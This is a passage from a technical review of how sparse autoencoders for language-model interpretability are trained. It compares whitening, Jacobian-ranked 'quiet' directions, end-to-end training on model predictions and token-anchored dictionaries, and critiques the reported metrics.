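Whitening improved probing by more than five points for both kinds of SAE. Disentanglement rose sharply for the ReLU SAEs but didn't change significantly for the TopK SAEs. The ReLU comparison is less clean because Sarawatula and Klindt kept the penalty's coefficients fixed, so the number of active latents may have changed with the scale of the data. Even after whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored below the ordinary TopK SAEs on both disentanglement measures.

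The share of cross-entropy that the splice fails to recover more than doubled for the ReLU SAEs, from 2.0% to 4.6%, and tripled for the TopK SAEs, from 1.0% to 3.2%, even though the losses in reconstruction look small. The baseline is also lenient, as Gao and colleagues pointed out.

Sarawatula and Klindt whiten the activations before the encoder, but convert the reconstruction back to the original scale before they compute the squared error. A large component therefore still counts more than a small one, so these results don't test the whitened loss described above. Simon and colleagues attribute the SAEBench gains to a reweighted loss, and Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that their SAEs may use capacity on noisy directions because all directions count equally, but neither explanation fits this procedure.

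Whitening changes the training. An ordinary encoder is linear, so it could learn the whitening step by itself, and the decoder could learn to undo it. *Shaped SAEs* makes this point about any linear maps wrapped around a TopK SAE. The whitened SAE starts from different latents, follows different gradients, and compares latents on a different scale when selecting which to keep. These differences are evidently enough to concentrate concepts in single latents.

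These results don't show which directions are reconstructed better after whitening. The TopK SAEs lost 4.4 points of explained variance, and the lowest-variance principal components hold too little variance to account for that, so some of the loss must fall on larger ones. A probe on one latent tests the encoder rather than the reconstruction, so it can't show whether low-variance concept directions are reconstructed better. Computing directional FVU along each principal component for Sarawatula and Klindt's SAEs, before and after whitening, would show which components improved.

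### Directions to which the output barely responds

A whitened loss assumes that all directions deserve equal care. *Shaped SAEs* tests a different ranking, based on how strongly the model's final layer responds to each direction. The starting point is the averaged Jacobian,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later token. The average runs over 1,000 short prompts. A singular value decomposition of $J$ ranks directions at layer $\ell$ by how much a small change along them alters the final layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 1,536 directions make up the "live" part, and the remaining 768 are "quiet".

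The quiet directions have low average influence, but they do not have low variance. At layer 12, an SAE trained on whole activations with 40 active latents left 9% of the variance unexplained, and one trained only on the live part left 16% of that part's variance unexplained. If the specialised SAE reconstructs the live part at least as well as the general one does, the live part holds at most 56% of the total variance (9/16). The quiet directions would then hold at least 44%, despite being only a third of the dimensions. The same reasoning puts their share at a third or more at layer 20.

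As described earlier, probes did as well or better without the quiet part. But these probes could use at most 32 entries of the activation vector. Discarding directions can't add information, so any improvement means the useful information became easier to find in a few entries. A dense probe on the whole vector might still lose accuracy.

The result is still evidence against treating poor reconstruction of any direction, even a quiet one, as a flaw in the SAE. Using SAE capacity on a direction needs some further justification, such as the direction's effect on the output or a probe that depends on it. Under a fully whitened loss, an SAE that dropped the 768 quiet directions would incur at least a third of the maximum error, even if no probe in the benchmark needed them.

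However, removing the quiet part lost more of the recovered cross-entropy than splicing in the general SAE's entire reconstruction, which lost 1–3%. One possible reason is that the Jacobian is an average, so a direction with little influence in general can matter a lot in particular contexts. Many small effects can also add up over 768 directions.

*Shaped SAEs* also trains SAEs that learn their own rescaling. A learned linear map transforms the activation, one set of unit vectors serves as both encoder and decoder, and a second learned map converts the result back. The maps would be redundant in a TopK SAE, where each latent has separate encoder and decoder directions, but they aren't here. Removing them lowered probing accuracy. With them, probes on a few latents beat those on several published SAEs on SAEBench, but the gains nearly disappeared on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues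 collected.

### Training on the model's predictions

An SAE can also learn directly which errors matter to the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, removed the squared error from the loss. They spliced the reconstruction into GPT-2 small during training, ran the remaining layers, and penalised the KL divergence between the resulting prediction $\hat{y}$ and the original prediction $y$:

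$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert z \rVert_1$$

The language model's weights stayed fixed. For small errors, the last-layer approximation from the previous section extends to a middle layer if the gradient $g_t$ of each token's logit replaces its unembedding direction. If we ignore effects on later tokens, the divergence is about half the variance of $g_t \cdot e$ over the tokens to which the model assigns high probability. An error that changes none of these tokens' logits relative to the others adds no divergence, however large it is.

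Braun and colleagues also trained a third kind of SAE, which adds the squared error of the activations at all later layers. The table compares three SAEs from layer 6 that damage the model's predictions about equally:

| Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents that ever fire | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
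| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the other two. With an equal number, the other two raised cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. An ordinary SAE therefore uses many of its active latents on directions that contribute little to predicting the next token. Making the ordinary dictionary larger or doubling its training data didn't eliminate the difference.

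Reconstruction gets worse along directions that the rest of the model ignores. The SAE trained on predictions alone can put arbitrary values along these directions, which can be worse than omitting them. Its reconstruction error was much larger at every later layer, and two such SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different features. Adding the later activations to the loss largely fixed both problems, because an arbitrary error at layer 6 usually carries through the residual stream to later layers. However, Braun and colleagues found a direction with little influence on the output that the ordinary SAE reproduced faithfully and the SAE with the added loss term didn't. A monitor that depended on such a direction would work better on the ordinary SAE.

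Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for ordinary SAEs. Two later projects used the idea only for final finetuning, Gemma Scope 2 on a few of its SAEs and ScopeSAE on its decoder.

### Anchoring latents to tokens

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, brought token directions into the dictionary without changing how the loss weighs errors. Each of the SAE's decoder directions $d_i$ has a score $s_i$, its highest cosine similarity with any token's embedding $w_v$:

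$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} - \lambda_{\text{anchor}} \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents, which equals the vocabulary size. Training therefore pulls each latent toward its nearest token, which becomes the latent's name.

The embeddings are the vectors the model uses to represent input tokens. They match the unembedding directions in GPT-2 but not in Llama-3.1-8B, so only the GPT-2 result concerns the directions that raise and lower the scores of output words.

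With anchoring, 89–94% of the SAE decoder directions at layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a token, as did 68.5% at the last layer. No direction in an ordinary SAE reached that level. Explained variance was 96.5% with and without anchoring, and cross-entropy after the splice was 4.17 with anchoring and 4.18 without it. In Llama, stronger anchoring aligned 92.8% of the directions at the first layer, but alignment was weaker in the middle of the model and unstable at the end of the model.

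Equal scores don't show that token directions are reconstructed any better. Zhang and colleagues report the error for the whole vector, and the explained variance of GPT-2 activations mostly measures how well PC1 is reconstructed. The alignment figures also count every latent, however rarely it fires. The reconstruction term gives no gradient to a latent that never fires, so the anchor can align that latent fully with a token without increasing the reconstruction error. The few thousand unaligned latents might therefore account for much of the reconstruction.

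A control by Zhang and colleagues supports this suspicion. They fixed the decoder to the embeddings and trained only the encoder. In GPT-2, explained variance averaged −43%, worse than returning the mean for every token. This control is harsher than necessary because it also lacks the decoder's constant vector, so it can't easily return the mean. But in Llama too, the fixed decoder explained essentially none of the variance, while the anchored SAE explained 93%.

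Anchoring at the last layers of Llama might work better with unembedding directions, which Zhang and colleagues leave for future work. Measuring the error along the "Paris" minus "Rome" direction before and after such anchoring would show whether a dictionary full of token directions reconstructs the choice between tokens more accurately.
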